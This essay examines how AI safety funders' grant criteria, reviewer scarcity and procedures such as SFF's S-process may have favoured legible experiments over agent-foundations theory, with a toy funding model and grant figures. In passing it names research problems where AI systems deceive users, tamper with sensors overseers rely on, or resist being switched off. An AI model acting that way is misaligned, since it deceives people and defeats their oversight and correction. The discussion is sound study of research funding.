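# How funders' grant criteria shaped AI safety research

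## How AI safety grants are decided and what makes a proposal easy to judge

AI safety research studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including by pursuing goals nobody intended. The companies that build the largest models do much of this work themselves. Researchers who work in universities, in nonprofits or independently depend mostly on grants, and a handful of foundations and government agencies supply most of the money. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expected to pass $1 billion in 2026.

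Funders giving money on this scale set grant criteria, which cover the topics they invite, who can apply, who reviews proposals, what evidence applicants must provide and what grantees must report afterwards. Criteria can favour a school of research without mentioning it. If grantmakers find experiments easier to assess than philosophy, and fund what they can assess, over the years more experimenters than philosophers will be able to work on AI safety full time. People in the field disagree about whether funders exerted a steady selection pressure of this kind, and in which direction.

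### Who gives the money

Funders differ in many ways, but for this purpose the main difference is who makes the choice.

| Kind of funder | Who picks the projects | Main examples in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation with one main donor | Salaried grantmakers | Coefficient Giving (money mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna); Schmidt Sciences (Eric and Wendy Schmidt) |
| Government science agency | Officials, usually advised by outside scientists | US National Science Foundation (NSF); UK AI Security Institute |
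| Agency run by programme directors | A person hired to design one programme and choose its projects | ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency; DARPA, the US defence research agency |
| Regranting fund | Individuals who each give away part of a larger donor's money | Manifund; the Survival and Flourishing Fund (Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz) |

Different kinds of funders sometimes pool their money. UK AISI says its Alignment Project, which has named its first 60 grantees, combines £27 million from governments, companies and foundations. ARIA concentrates £59 million on one programme, *Safeguarded AI*, which works on mathematical guarantees for AI-written software and other critical systems. Nora Ammann now directs the programme.

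Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen private funders as of 1 November. Six of them had neither an open call nor a general application form. By the bulletin's estimates, those six expected to give about $710 million in 2026, while the six that took general applications expected to give about $142 million. Some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. The thirteenth funder, Coefficient Giving, runs a few open calls but finds most of its grantees itself.

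### From the call to the final report

One way to get an AI safety grant is to answer an open call, a public request for proposals on listed topics. In 2026, for example, Schmidt Sciences offered between $300,000 and $1 million for methods to detect and steer deceptive behaviour in language models, according to Ohio State's *Event Recap*. The choice of topics can already favour work that is easy to judge, because people tend to list what they understand. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) described its 21 topics as "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". A list also can't include an idea that nobody at the funder has had. EA Funds, a charity that runs several small grant funds, gave that as a reason for taking open-ended applications when it launched its Transformative AI Fund in August 2026.

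Some funders also limit eligibility to institutions. AI Forge, a joint programme of DARPA and the NSF, funds university-led research on challenges defined in a government report, according to NSF's *AI Forge*. When the organisers first asked universities what they could offer, *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* required each university to send a single response, authorised by its vice president for research, its provost or someone of equal rank. Nearly 130 responses arrived, according to DARPA's *AI Forge*. A theorist working alone has no such official to authorise a response, so she cannot submit her idea, however good it is. Accepting only university staff probably also favours researchers with published papers, since universities hire and promote largely on that basis.

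Small funds have filled some of the gap. The Long-Term Future Fund, which the Transformative AI Fund replaced, accepted applications from individuals. From 2017 onwards it made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each. According to Manifund, the outgoing managers named institutional friction over grants to individuals as one of their reasons for closing the fund.

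In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy first asked for a 300-word expression of interest, then invited strong applicants to send research plans and a budget. For small grants, it expected to decide after a short video call. This process favors applicants who can say in 300 words which models they will test and what they will count over those whose problem takes 3,000 words to explain.

The choice of reviewer matters as much as the form. A panel of university scientists will apply the standards of its discipline, whereas a foundation's grantmaker or a programme director can act on a personal view. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant in 2026 needed active sign-off from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Depending on what those two people know, this arrangement can help an unusual proposal that a panel would have voted down, or it can lead to the proposal's rejection.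 According to *What's wrong with grantmaking*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, an applicant must diagnose what the field lacks, design a project and offer to run it, and the grantmaker must evaluate all of that at once. The diagnosis behind the deception study is uncontroversial, so the grantmaker only has to judge the project and the applicant.

Before making an award, a funder may demand validation, or evidence that a method does what the applicant claims. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* sets the goal of tests with construct validity (the test measures the property it is named after) and predictive validity (the score predicts behaviour elsewhere). In guidance for its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy suggested that a new test of one kind of misbehaviour should ideally measure both how well a model avoids it and how much general ability the model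 loses. These are good demands to make of an experiment, but it is much less clear how a project that produces a definition could satisfy them.

Grantees report on their work after the money is spent, and papers are the easiest results to count. The public website for AI Forge already has a counter for "Published Outcomes". GovSignals' *About AI Forge* showed it at zero, alongside 129 participating institutions and no active projects. Counting papers suits fields where a project produces one within a year. A theorist who spends three years discovering that a promising definition fails has learned something, but may have no paper to report or to list in her next application.

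### What "legible" means

Research is legible when an outside expert can judge its quality from papers, experiments, proofs or measurements, without having to study the author's ideas at length. Legibility is a matter of degree and depends on which experts are available.

Mathematical work can also be legible, although the standard example is an experiment on an existing AI system. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) asked whether an automatic gate, such as a test suite, can decide which of an AI agent's proposed changes to itself are real improvements. The gate must always stop and return yes or no. Their proof constructs a program that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the answer was yes and well if it was no. Either answer is therefore wrong, so no gate can accept every improvement and nothing else. The argument involves no experiment, and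 the paper's three main theorems also have a version in Lean, a system in which a computer checks each step of a proof, so a sceptical reviewer can run the check.

Lean can check the paper's proofs, but it cannot check whether the definition of an improvement captures what people want from real agents. This limit matters because Moser and colleagues describe their proof techniques as classical and the formal model as their contribution.

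Theory can also attract very large grants. Coefficient Giving's biggest AI safety grant, $160 million, went in 2026 to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that combines theory with experiments. The decision took six weeks from the first conversation. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* argues that theory has "more sources of ground truth than empirical metric climbing", presumably because a proof either holds or does not, while a benchmark score can rise without the model becoming any safer.

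Whether work is formally published is separate from how easy it is to judge. Much AI safety writing first appears on sites such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and people discuss it there rather than in journals or at conferences. For example, *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, a LessWrong essay, received more than 200 points from readers' votes, a place on the site's curated list, and long debate in the comments. That is a kind of review, but most of the reviewers already know the subject well, and a professor on a grant panel can't easily tell what a score of 200 indicates about the essay's quality. She could easily judge an experiment posted on the same site with its code and data, even if no journal had published it.

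The essay also bears on whether legible work is good work. It calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it. It argues that researchers and funders are likely to miss the same problems that leaders and policymakers miss, and so neglect them. It also argues that solving only the legible problems might do harm, by giving leaders the confidence to deploy a system while the obscure problems remain. Several commenters replied that companies release systems with well-known problems unsolved anyway, which seems a fair objection to the claim about harm but doesn't affect the claim about neglect. Separately, Schmidt Sciences complains that many current safety tests are brittle, highly correlated with one another and easy to "train to". The results of such tests may be poor evidence even though an outsider can read them in a minute.

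### Two proposals

A reviewer of the professor's proposed deception study can ask how she defines deception (say, a reply that contradicts information the model was given), whether two people labelling the same conversations agree, which models she will test and what it will cost. He can also check the statistics before funding it. If she sampled 1,000 conversations and found 50 deceptive replies, the rate would be 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 3.6 to 6.4 per cent, and he can decide whether that is precise enough to be useful. He cannot tell in advance whether her staged conversations resemble real use or whether the result will hold for next year's models, but they both know that these questions are open.

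A proposal to define what it means for an agent to trust its successor belongs to agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of how an ideal reasoning agent would work. People associate this field most closely with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Its founding text is Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014). In a 2016 update to *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), MIRI said it had given the paper this new title to distinguish the agenda from another it would pursue in parallel.

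Soares and Fallenstein argue that testing alone cannot justify confidence in a system smarter than its makers. They cite an evolutionary search program that engineers set to design an oscillator. It instead turned the tracks of a circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Testing in a simulation that left out those computers would not have revealed this solution. Soares and Fallenstein propose first working out exactly what problem a system should solve, much as the idea of a tree of possible moves came before practical chess programs.

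The successor problem arises because an agent that improves itself, or builds a better agent, must rely on something whose choices it cannot predict in detail. One natural rule is to trust the successor if it acts only on what it can prove to be safe. To adopt that rule, the agent has to accept that whatever the successor proves is true. If both reason in the same formal system, the agent is then trusting its own proofs. But the logician Martin Löb showed that if such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can already prove P. If P is "0 = 1", an agent that trusts all its own proofs can therefore prove that 0 = 1. An agent that trusts its successor without requiring reasons can fail in a different way. If it has a single task to finish, it can decide each day that tomorrow's self will do it, and never do it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of such problems, describes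 both difficulties and notes that results so far cover only limited kinds of decision procedure, such as agents that aim for "good enough".

A logician reviewing this proposal could confirm the statement of Löb's theorem, but she could check new theorems only after the research produced them. At the proposal stage, she has to judge whether the applicant's notion of trust is the right one, whether solving the idealised case would help with any system that might be built, and whether three years is a sensible time to spend on it. Those judgements require long immersion in the subject, which a reviewer of legible research doesn't need. Soares and Fallenstein deliberately chose "uncrowded" problems, so there may also be few outside experts to ask. They left out program verification, which they considered crucial, mainly because a lively research community was already studying it.

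If AI safety has many deception studies and few successor studies, funders are not necessarily the cause. Their criteria may have strengthened an existing interest in machine learning by rewarding proposals that reviewers could check. Funders may instead have offset that interest by paying for theory that no university department would have hosted. Or they may only have followed it, because language models gave researchers something to experiment on, and most researchers might have taken that up whoever was paying.

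## The view that funders pushed research towards machine learning

In December 2024 John Wentworth, a researcher who works mainly on theory, published a post-mortem of AI alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to make systems pursue the goals people intend. *The Field of AI Alignment* opens with the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is there. Wentworth thinks most alignment researchers are likewise searching where it is easiest to look. He takes this as given, linking to earlier essays for the argument, and tries to explain how it happened.

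### Wentworth's post-mortem

In this explanation, an invented newcomer called Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even where people cannot check. Another, Bob, spends his on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. Alice learns why her problem is hard, sees that she is making no progress, and either moves to governance work or carries on until her funders notice that she has no results and stop paying her. Bob has some small results, "so he keeps going and funders keep funding him". His progress is easier to see than his work's effect on humanity's survival, and "the selection pressure rewards that easy metric". According to the explanation, this process, repeated over many careers, leaves most of the field working on problems like Bob's.

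No one in Wentworth's story behaves badly. The funders judge Alice's lack of output correctly, and Wentworth allows that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones under this model.

Wentworth's argument is also about easy and hard problems, which is not quite the same distinction as machine learning and theory. In the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment*, he exempted much of interpretability from his criticism, although this study of what happens inside neural networks is largely experimental. He thought it would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if researchers had about ten times as long as they seem to have. His argument applies to machine learning in general only if experiments on existing models produce visible results sooner than theory does. That seems true, since a few months of work with a language model usually produces at least a graph.

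Wentworth does not mainly blame funders either. He describes a third newcomer, Carol, who notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She wonders for a few seconds whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees nowhere to begin, and turns back to something easier, all before any grantmaker has read her work. He puts most of the blame on recruitment, because student clubs in effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good) bring in ordinary science undergraduates, while he thinks the hard problems need roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist.

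The evidence for that last claim is weak. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* reported figures from MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors. Only about 20 per cent of recent participants were undergraduates, and about half were working professionals. Student groups ranked sixth among the sources of applicants. If the field does neglect its hard problems, selection would therefore have to explain more of the neglect, at least among people who enter through MATS. But Wentworth gives no count of grants or rejected proposals, so his account of selection is plausible but illustrated only by an invented example.

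### The amplification argument

Alice and Bob need only funders who look at output. Some people in the field suspect a more active influence. One commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* named "the incentive landscape around the OpenPhil/Anthropic school of thought" as a problem roughly as central as the one Wentworth had picked. Spelled out, the argument that funders amplified the pull of machine learning has four premises:

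1. Funders rely on a small number of reviewers.
2. Reviewers judge best the work that resembles their own field.
3. Applicants learn what gets money and rewrite their plans.
4. Funded professors train the next applicants, some of whom become reviewers.

A slight preference for experiments in one round of grants reinforces itself, because it leaves more experimenters to apply for grants and judge applications in the next. In medicine, a failed clinical trial eventually interrupts this kind of cycle. AI safety has no equivalent trial for systems more capable than their makers, so a mistaken preference could last a long time.

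Reviewers are scarce. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads a grantmaking team at Coefficient Giving, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that a new recruit would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. His organisation had closed an open call because it lacked the staff to both run it and search for founders of new projects. A proposal that takes three weeks to understand therefore competes for reviewers' time with several that take three days each.

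One objection is that some grantmakers design projects and recruit founders rather than just waiting for reviewers' scores. It is also unclear whether good applicants were going unfunded. Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its technical work, but added that when his team looked for missed opportunities it was "somewhat surprised at how few excellent, shovel-ready" ones it found. His team's search is relevant evidence, though an experimenter can have a "shovel-ready" project much more easily than someone with a half-formed definition of trust.

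Wentworth himself reported in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023) that in the previous few years grantmakers could generally fund everything they found promising and still have money left over. So when a theorist was refused a grant in those years, it was usually because no funder found her proposal promising enough, not because a rival's work was easier to judge. The argument therefore depends heavily on how well funders could tell which proposals were promising.

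The guide to Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals, *TAIS RFP*, set a high bar for research on the nature of agency, partly because its grantmakers "may lack the expertise" to tell useful proposals from misdirected ones. Commenters on *The Field of AI Alignment* discussed the same difficulty from the applicant's side. One pointed out that Darwin and Einstein went years without publishable results on their main questions. Another replied that if good work stays illegible for years, "it's hard to decide who to fund", and offered no solution. A third mentioned that Darwin sent at least 7,591 letters and Einstein more than 14,500, without knowing how many were technical. If many were, informed friends could follow the unpublished work, and a funder could have asked them about it.

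Sharing a field with the applicant does not guarantee good judgement, however. In the same discussion, a commenter recalled that many academics disliked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and that almost nobody initially noticed the company's paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve with size. Making models bigger did not seem novel. Machine-learning experts therefore undervalued experiments in their own field that turned out to be among the most important of the decade. A panel of such experts might still favour machine learning over philosophy, but the claim that they judge their field well looks weaker than the claim that they prefer it.

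A stronger objection is that reviewers may reject illegible work because they understand it well enough to doubt it. A commenter on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* suggested that legibility might correlate fairly well with importance, suspected that many neglected problems had "been neglected for good reason", and asked for examples. Wei Dai, who wrote the essay, answered with a list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025). One entry is that attackers will probably keep an advantage over defenders, which would weaken any strategy of speeding up defensive technology. Dai also singles out whether AI systems will be competent at philosophy, a problem he considers "largely still illegible and hence neglected". The list shows that the complaint refers to specific problems. It will not persuade readers who doubt that those problems matter, and a grantmaker with a week to decide is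 in the same position.

The claim that applicants adapt is supported by better testimony. A junior researcher commenting on *The Field of AI Alignment* described a "paper grind" that had led to burnout, and said that short grants, which demand visible progress, had delayed the decision to give it up. Another commenter imagined a newcomer who could do original thinking on $30,000 a year but instead joins MATS, applies for an extension, writes a grant application and starts choosing among fashionable experimental topics. A defender of MATS rejected most of this, but agreed that new researchers shouldn't feel pushed into competitive grant applications so early, and wanted some of them to have one or two years without the pressure of six-month grants. This agreement deserves some weight because it comes from someone who disputes the general charge.

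Applicants can also adapt to criteria that they wrongly believe a funder has. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Muehlhauser complained of a growing number of misconceptions about what Open Philanthropy's teams for catastrophic risks would fund and why. If he was right, some people were dropping ideas that the funder might have supported. Imagined criteria affect researchers in the same way as real ones, but the remedy is clearer communication, because loosening the actual criteria would not correct the misconceptions.

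These researchers might not have done theory even without grants. The junior researcher also valued having one good paper because it makes later opportunities easier to get, including jobs at companies and universities. A programme such as MATS may change people's plans by giving them good arguments. Some of the adaptation also looks more like Carol's retreat than obedience to a funder. Another commenter recalled people saying openly, five years before, that the real problems were too hard and that they would do something else and "see if I can get funding" for it.

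The premise about professors has the least support of the four. Training appears to have tilted towards experiments. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* complained that BlueDot, which runs introductory courses in AI safety, had dropped its module on agent foundations, and that three-fifths of the articles in one short course were about training models on human or AI feedback. But this is evidence about introductory courses rather than professors' laboratories, and a professor of machine learning would have trained students in machine learning with or without a safety grant. Those students would also take years to become grantmakers, since a doctorate takes about five years. The largest funder may not draw its grantmakers from them at all. Muehlhauser says that generalist grantmakers are often suitable straight out of an undergraduate degree, and names four people on his own team who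 joined early in their careers. The premise fits agencies that convene panels of academics much better.

In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo, a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, dates a partial turn towards a "more pragmatic and empirical approach" to around the time when OpenAI was founded and Open Philanthropy became active in the field. This timing fits the amplification argument but cannot settle whether it is correct. Ngo gives most of his attention to the arguments of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and to the AI companies. He treats money mostly as one of several social ties that make people reluctant to question the approach they share.

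### Dependence on one donor

A related complaint is that AI safety depends too much on a single source of money, so one donor's dislikes limit the whole field. This has happened with whole topics. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, wrote in an Effective Altruism Forum update that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, was "now open to supporting" work on whether AI systems could matter morally. It would also consider, case by case, a wider range of proposals in a few other areas, including macrostrategy, the study of humanity's long-term prospects. For a time, then, Open Philanthropy's staff could not direct its main donor's money to some subjects, however well they understood them.

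That is evidence of dependence, but not of a preference for machine learning. A donor can exclude a topic because it is controversial, and would then reject even a perfectly legible study of it. Dependence adds to the amplification argument because if one team of reviewers misjudges an applicant, the applicant has few others to ask.

### A model of two funding rules

The model below shows roughly how big a gap reviewers' uncertainty alone could produce. Its numbers are illustrative and are not estimates of any real funder's behaviour.

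Suppose the true values of legible and illegible proposals follow the same normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A reviewer gives each proposal a score equal to its true value plus a random error, which has a standard deviation of 0.5 for legible work and 2 for illegible work. If she knows how unreliable her scores are, she should pull them towards the average. Her best estimate of a proposal's value is its score divided by 1 + σ², where σ is the error's standard deviation. She therefore divides legible scores by 1.25 and illegible ones by 5, so a score of 2 becomes an expected value of 1.6 for an experiment and 0.4 for a piece of philosophy.

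If the funder supports every proposal whose expected value after review exceeds 1, a legible proposal needs a score above 1.25 and an illegible one needs a score above 5. About 13.2 per cent of legible proposals and 1.3 per cent of illegible ones score that high. Given equal numbers of applications, the funder therefore makes about ten times as many legible grants, although the two kinds of work are equally good.

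In this model, theory loses out even though nobody is prejudiced against it. Given the reviewer's information, every funded proposal clears the bar and every rejected one falls short, so the damage is visible only in the totals. About 2.3 per cent of legible proposals, and the same share of illegible ones, have a true value above 2. The funder supports nearly all of these high-value proposals when they are legible, but only about a tenth when they are not.

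A funder who cares mostly about rare, large successes, as in hits-based giving, might instead require only a 10 per cent chance that the true value exceeds 2.

| Funder's rule | Legible proposals funded | Illegible proposals funded | Share funded of legible proposals worth over 2 | Share funded of illegible proposals worth over 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value above 1 | 13.2% | 1.3% | 98% | 10% |
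| At least a 10% chance that value exceeds 2 | 5.5% | 2.8% | 84% | 18% |

A funder using the first rule would fund an experiment with a score of 1.5 and reject a theoretical proposal with a score of 4.5, while a funder using the second would do the opposite. The experiment has an expected value of 1.2 but less than a 4 per cent chance of being worth more than 2. The theoretical proposal has an expected value of only 0.9 but an 11 per cent chance of being worth more than 2, because the reviewer knows so little about it.

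Favouring upside closes most of the gap, cutting the ratio of legible to illegible grants from about ten to one to about two to one. But part of that drop comes from rejecting experiments, and the funder still misses more than four-fifths of the best illegible proposals, because changing the rule gives the reviewer no new information. Better reviewers help more than changing the rule does. If specialists could halve the error on illegible work, from 2 to 1, the funder would support 7.9 per cent of it under the original rule.

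Having more funders also helps. If five funders apply the original rule, their reviewers err independently, and none knows of the others' refusals, at least one will fund about 6 per cent of illegible proposals and 26 per cent of legible ones, a ratio of between four and five to one. If all five hire reviewers with the same training, the errors will not be independent and the benefit will be smaller.

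The model's result depends heavily on the assumption that legible and illegible proposals are equally good on average. Under the original rule, illegible proposals would have to be half a standard deviation better to be funded at the same rate as legible ones. If they were half a standard deviation worse, the funder would support about one in 2,500 of them. Someone who thinks most agent foundations research is poor can therefore accept the model and still think a very large gap in funding rates is mostly deserved.

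The model also assumes that the same people submit the same proposals whatever the funder's criteria. In practice, a theorist who expects a refusal may propose an experiment instead, or stop applying. The funder's records would then show a fairly high acceptance rate for the few theoretical proposals it still received.

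## The view that funders protected research universities would not support

On the opposing view, private donors can fund research without the agreement of a university department or a review panel. A donor can pay a theorist with no doctorate or papers just because one person the donor trusts thinks her idea might be important. If donors did this often enough, they offset the pull toward machine learning, and much of agent foundations would not exist as paid work without them.

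### Karnofsky's case for unlikely bets

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, published an essay on hits-based giving, which means funding many projects that will probably fail because a few may succeed enormously. He compared a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 deaths with one that had a 90 per cent chance of achieving nothing and a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so he regarded them as equally promising. He was willing to fund work with a more than 90 per cent chance of failure if success would achieve enough. He cited Katharine McCormick, who, according to a history of the contraceptive pill, was the only funder of the crucial early research. He acknowledged that such stories may leave out many failures, but he thought the list of comparable philanthropists was short enough that the successes were still meaningful.

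Karnofsky then described several sensible-sounding rules that he thought would exclude the biggest successes. He did not want to require strong evidence, since gathering it takes money and time, and an idea that already has it has usually found other funders. He wanted staff to know what experts thought without deferring to them. He considered it a bad sign if no expert agreed with Open Philanthropy, but where experts disagreed with one another, he wanted staff to learn enough to take a side. He also worried that staff would avoid a grant because its public justification looked too hard to write, so he had other employees write the public account after the decision-makers had approved the basic idea.

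Karnofsky wanted few people to decide on grants, because he thought a compromise among many was usually defensible but rarely extraordinary. Grants at that time formally needed approval from him and Cari Tuna. He hoped that the person who knew most about each cause would eventually decide its grants in practice.

The rules in Karnofsky's essay suit a proposal to define trust between an agent and its successor very well, but they depend on the funder's expertise. In his ideal grant, "a trusted staff member with deep knowledge" of the cause is excited about a person whose approach few others appreciate. The essay offers little help to a funder with no such staff member, and Open Philanthropy later doubted its own expertise on the nature of agency. An expensive bet on an untested experimental laboratory fits the rules equally well, so they don't favour theory.

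### A fund run by working researchers

The Long-Term Future Fund came closer to Karnofsky's ideal, on a much smaller budget. According to its *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), the fund relied largely on people who spent most of their time on the kind of work they wanted grantees to do, and a minority of it on grants. In its spring 2019 round, the fund combined independent votes with discussion aimed at consensus (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019). By May 2021 it had three regular managers, who were also inviting guests such as the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger to make grants under supervision. A reviewer might well have read a theorist's posts before she applied.

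Wentworth received one of these grants. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) reports that the fund's managers gave him $35,000 to work independently on the natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly the idea that different minds studying the same world will settle on the same concepts. The managers cited the quality of his earlier work and its influence on leading safety researchers. A professor outside the field could not have checked that reason without asking those researchers. Still, the managers described the project as testing "an empirical claim", so Wentworth did have something to measure, even though he was a theorist.

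The fund also paid Vanessa Kosoy $100,000 to develop a mathematical theory of artificial general intelligence and its alignment. In 2019 it gave Nikhil Kunapuli $30,000 to study how complex biological systems explore safely and handle unfamiliar conditions. The manager responsible described this as "deconfusion research", an attempt to replace muddled concepts with usable ones. Probably no university panel would have had an obvious place for it.

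These sums mostly paid for time. The Long-Term Future Fund's *A qualitative case for LTFF* estimated that $1 million buys about ten person-years of work. At that rate, Kosoy's grant would pay for a year of work and Wentworth's for about four months.

The same managers also paid to train experimenters. Between January 2022 and April 2023, they recommended $13.0 million and paid out 327 grants (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023). One grant of $316,000, nine times what Wentworth received in 2021, went to the programme now called MATS. The managers approved 37.4 per cent of all applications and half of those that passed an initial screening, which is generous by academic standards. These rates cover every kind of applicant, so theorists may have done better or worse.

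Part-time managers could also lack the expertise to judge technical research. In its March 2024 payout report, the Long-Term Future Fund (2024) compared independent work on sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating a neural network's internal signals into interpretable parts, with similar work at Anthropic. A senior figure in the field objected that Anthropic's work was much more valuable because only its evidence was strong enough for others to build on. The manager found this plausible but admitted lacking the technical expertise to settle it. Yet the dispute was about experiments, which outsiders should find relatively easy to judge.

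### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund turns opinions into grants

Committees tend to drop proposals that one member loves and the others don't understand. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, designed its procedure to avoid this. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and has repeatedly evaluated applications as one of the fund's recommenders, describes the procedure in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024).

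1. Advisers called speculation granters read the applications and can send money at once. An applicant who receives at least $10,000 this way enters the main round.
2. Each recommender draws a curve for each applicant, showing how much good she thinks the next dollar would do once the applicant has received, say, $50,000 or $200,000.
3. The recommenders discuss their disagreements and revise their curves.
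4. Tallinn and any other donors decide how much money each recommender controls.
5. A computer program gives the recommenders turns. On each turn it assigns $1,000 of one recommender's money to the applicant whose next dollar she values most, counting what everyone has given so far. It stops when the money runs out.

Suppose six recommenders control $100,000 each and there are two applicants, a testing laboratory and a theorist. All six value the laboratory's first dollar at 6 points and each further dollar at steadily less, reaching zero at $1 million. Five of them see no value in the theorist's project. The sixth values the theorist's first dollar at 9 points, with the value falling steadily to zero at $150,000. On every turn, the sixth recommender values the theorist's next $1,000 more than the laboratory's, and so gives the theorist the full $100,000.

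If the six had instead averaged their curves and spent the pooled $600,000 accordingly, the theorist would have got nothing. Even after the laboratory had received the whole $600,000, its next dollar would have been worth 2.4 points, compared with 1.5 points for the theorist's first dollar.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) allows a rough comparison of the two rules. Twelve recommenders worked in a main track, a freedom track or a fairness track. The fund added an imaginary thirteenth recommender, which had some money of its own and used the average of everyone's curves. The round's recommendations totaled $34.33 million. The table shows, in thousands of dollars, the amounts for MIRI and for researchers and groups working on agent foundations or closely related theory.

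| Recipient | Main track | Freedom track | Fairness track | Imaginary average recommender | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | 251 | 195 | 0 | 147 | 593 |
| John Wentworth | 108 | 120 | 0 | 30 | 258 |
| Agent Foundations Field Network (two grants) | 43 | 161 | 0 | 40 | 244 |
| David Lorell | 80 | 110 | 0 | 40 | 230 |
| James Payor | 105 | 34 | 0 | 63 | 202 |
| Computational Rational Agents Laboratory | 47 | 71 | 0 | 22 | 140 |
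| MIRI | 46 | 1,561 | 0 | 0 | 1,607 |

Excluding MIRI, the theorists received about $1.67 million, or 4.9 per cent of the round. By the Long-Term Future Fund's estimate, that pays for about 17 person-years.

Each of these theory applicants drew money from two tracks, so none depended on a single enthusiastic recommender. Together they received 9.6 per cent of the money that a hypothetical recommender with the group's average views would have given. The group's average opinion therefore favoured theory, if anything, more than the turn-taking did. The comparison is loose, because a small budget goes first to applicants whose initial dollars look most useful, and these applicants asked for little for this round. Tallinn's recommenders were also not typical reviewers. The main track included Nate Soares, who co-wrote the founding text of agent foundations, and Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive.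 The choice of reviewers seems to have protected theory at least as much as the procedure did.

MIRI is a better example of what a champion can do. The freedom track supplied 97 per cent of its money and the average recommender supplied none. By 2025, however, MIRI worked mainly on policy and public communication. Most of its award was a matching pledge, which Tallinn would pay only as other donors gave.

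The theorists still needed some kind of institution. The Survival and Flourishing Fund cannot recommend money to an independent researcher without a fiscal sponsor, meaning a charity that takes legal responsibility for the grant. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, was to receive Wentworth's and Lorell's 2025 grants on their behalf. Its role was roughly that of a university's grants office, but it did not require them to fit into a department.

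### Prizes for finished work

Prize judges assess finished work, so they do not have to predict whether a line of thought will lead anywhere. In late 2017 Mowshowitz and the programmer Vladimir Slepnev launched the AI Alignment Prize with money from Paul Christiano, and accepted forum posts as entries. The first round paid six winners $15,000 in total. The largest award, $5,000, went to Scott Garrabrant for classifying the ways a measure stops being useful once somebody optimises for it. In the fourth round, Garrabrant and Abram Demski shared a $10,000 prize for *Embedded Agency*, the survey that covers the successor problem.

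The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, ran a larger contest in early 2022 on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem that Wentworth's invented newcomer Alice gave up on. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. None of the winners solved the problem, but the contest showed one way to make theoretical work easier to follow and judge. Entrants proposed a method for training an honest AI system, and the judges looked for a scenario in which the method would fail. One convincing counterexample was enough to reject a proposal, and a newcomer could follow the argument. The Long-Term Future Fund later spent $72,000 on a retreat for the winners.

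The Alignment Awards followed at the end of 2022, with support from Open Philanthropy and advertised prizes of up to $100,000. One contest was about how to stop a system from learning a goal that fits its training but goes wrong in other situations. The other was about how to design a system that does not resist being switched off. The winners included the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who used decision theory to address the second problem.

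Prizes could reward theory that no journal had accepted, but they could not support many people while they worked. At the Long-Term Future Fund's rate, $10,000 covers about five weeks of a researcher's work. Garrabrant and Demski were able to write a long survey because MIRI already employed them.

### Whose money it was

In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund was short of money and asked the Survival and Flourishing Fund for between $1 million and $1.5 million. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021) reported in *July 2021* that it had received $675,000 from Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2023 Open Philanthropy agreed to match other people's donations to the Long-Term Future Fund, as part of a reorganisation meant to make EA Funds more independent of Open Philanthropy. A theorist who had failed to interest Open Philanthropy could therefore still be supported partly by its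 money, although different people had decided to award the grant.

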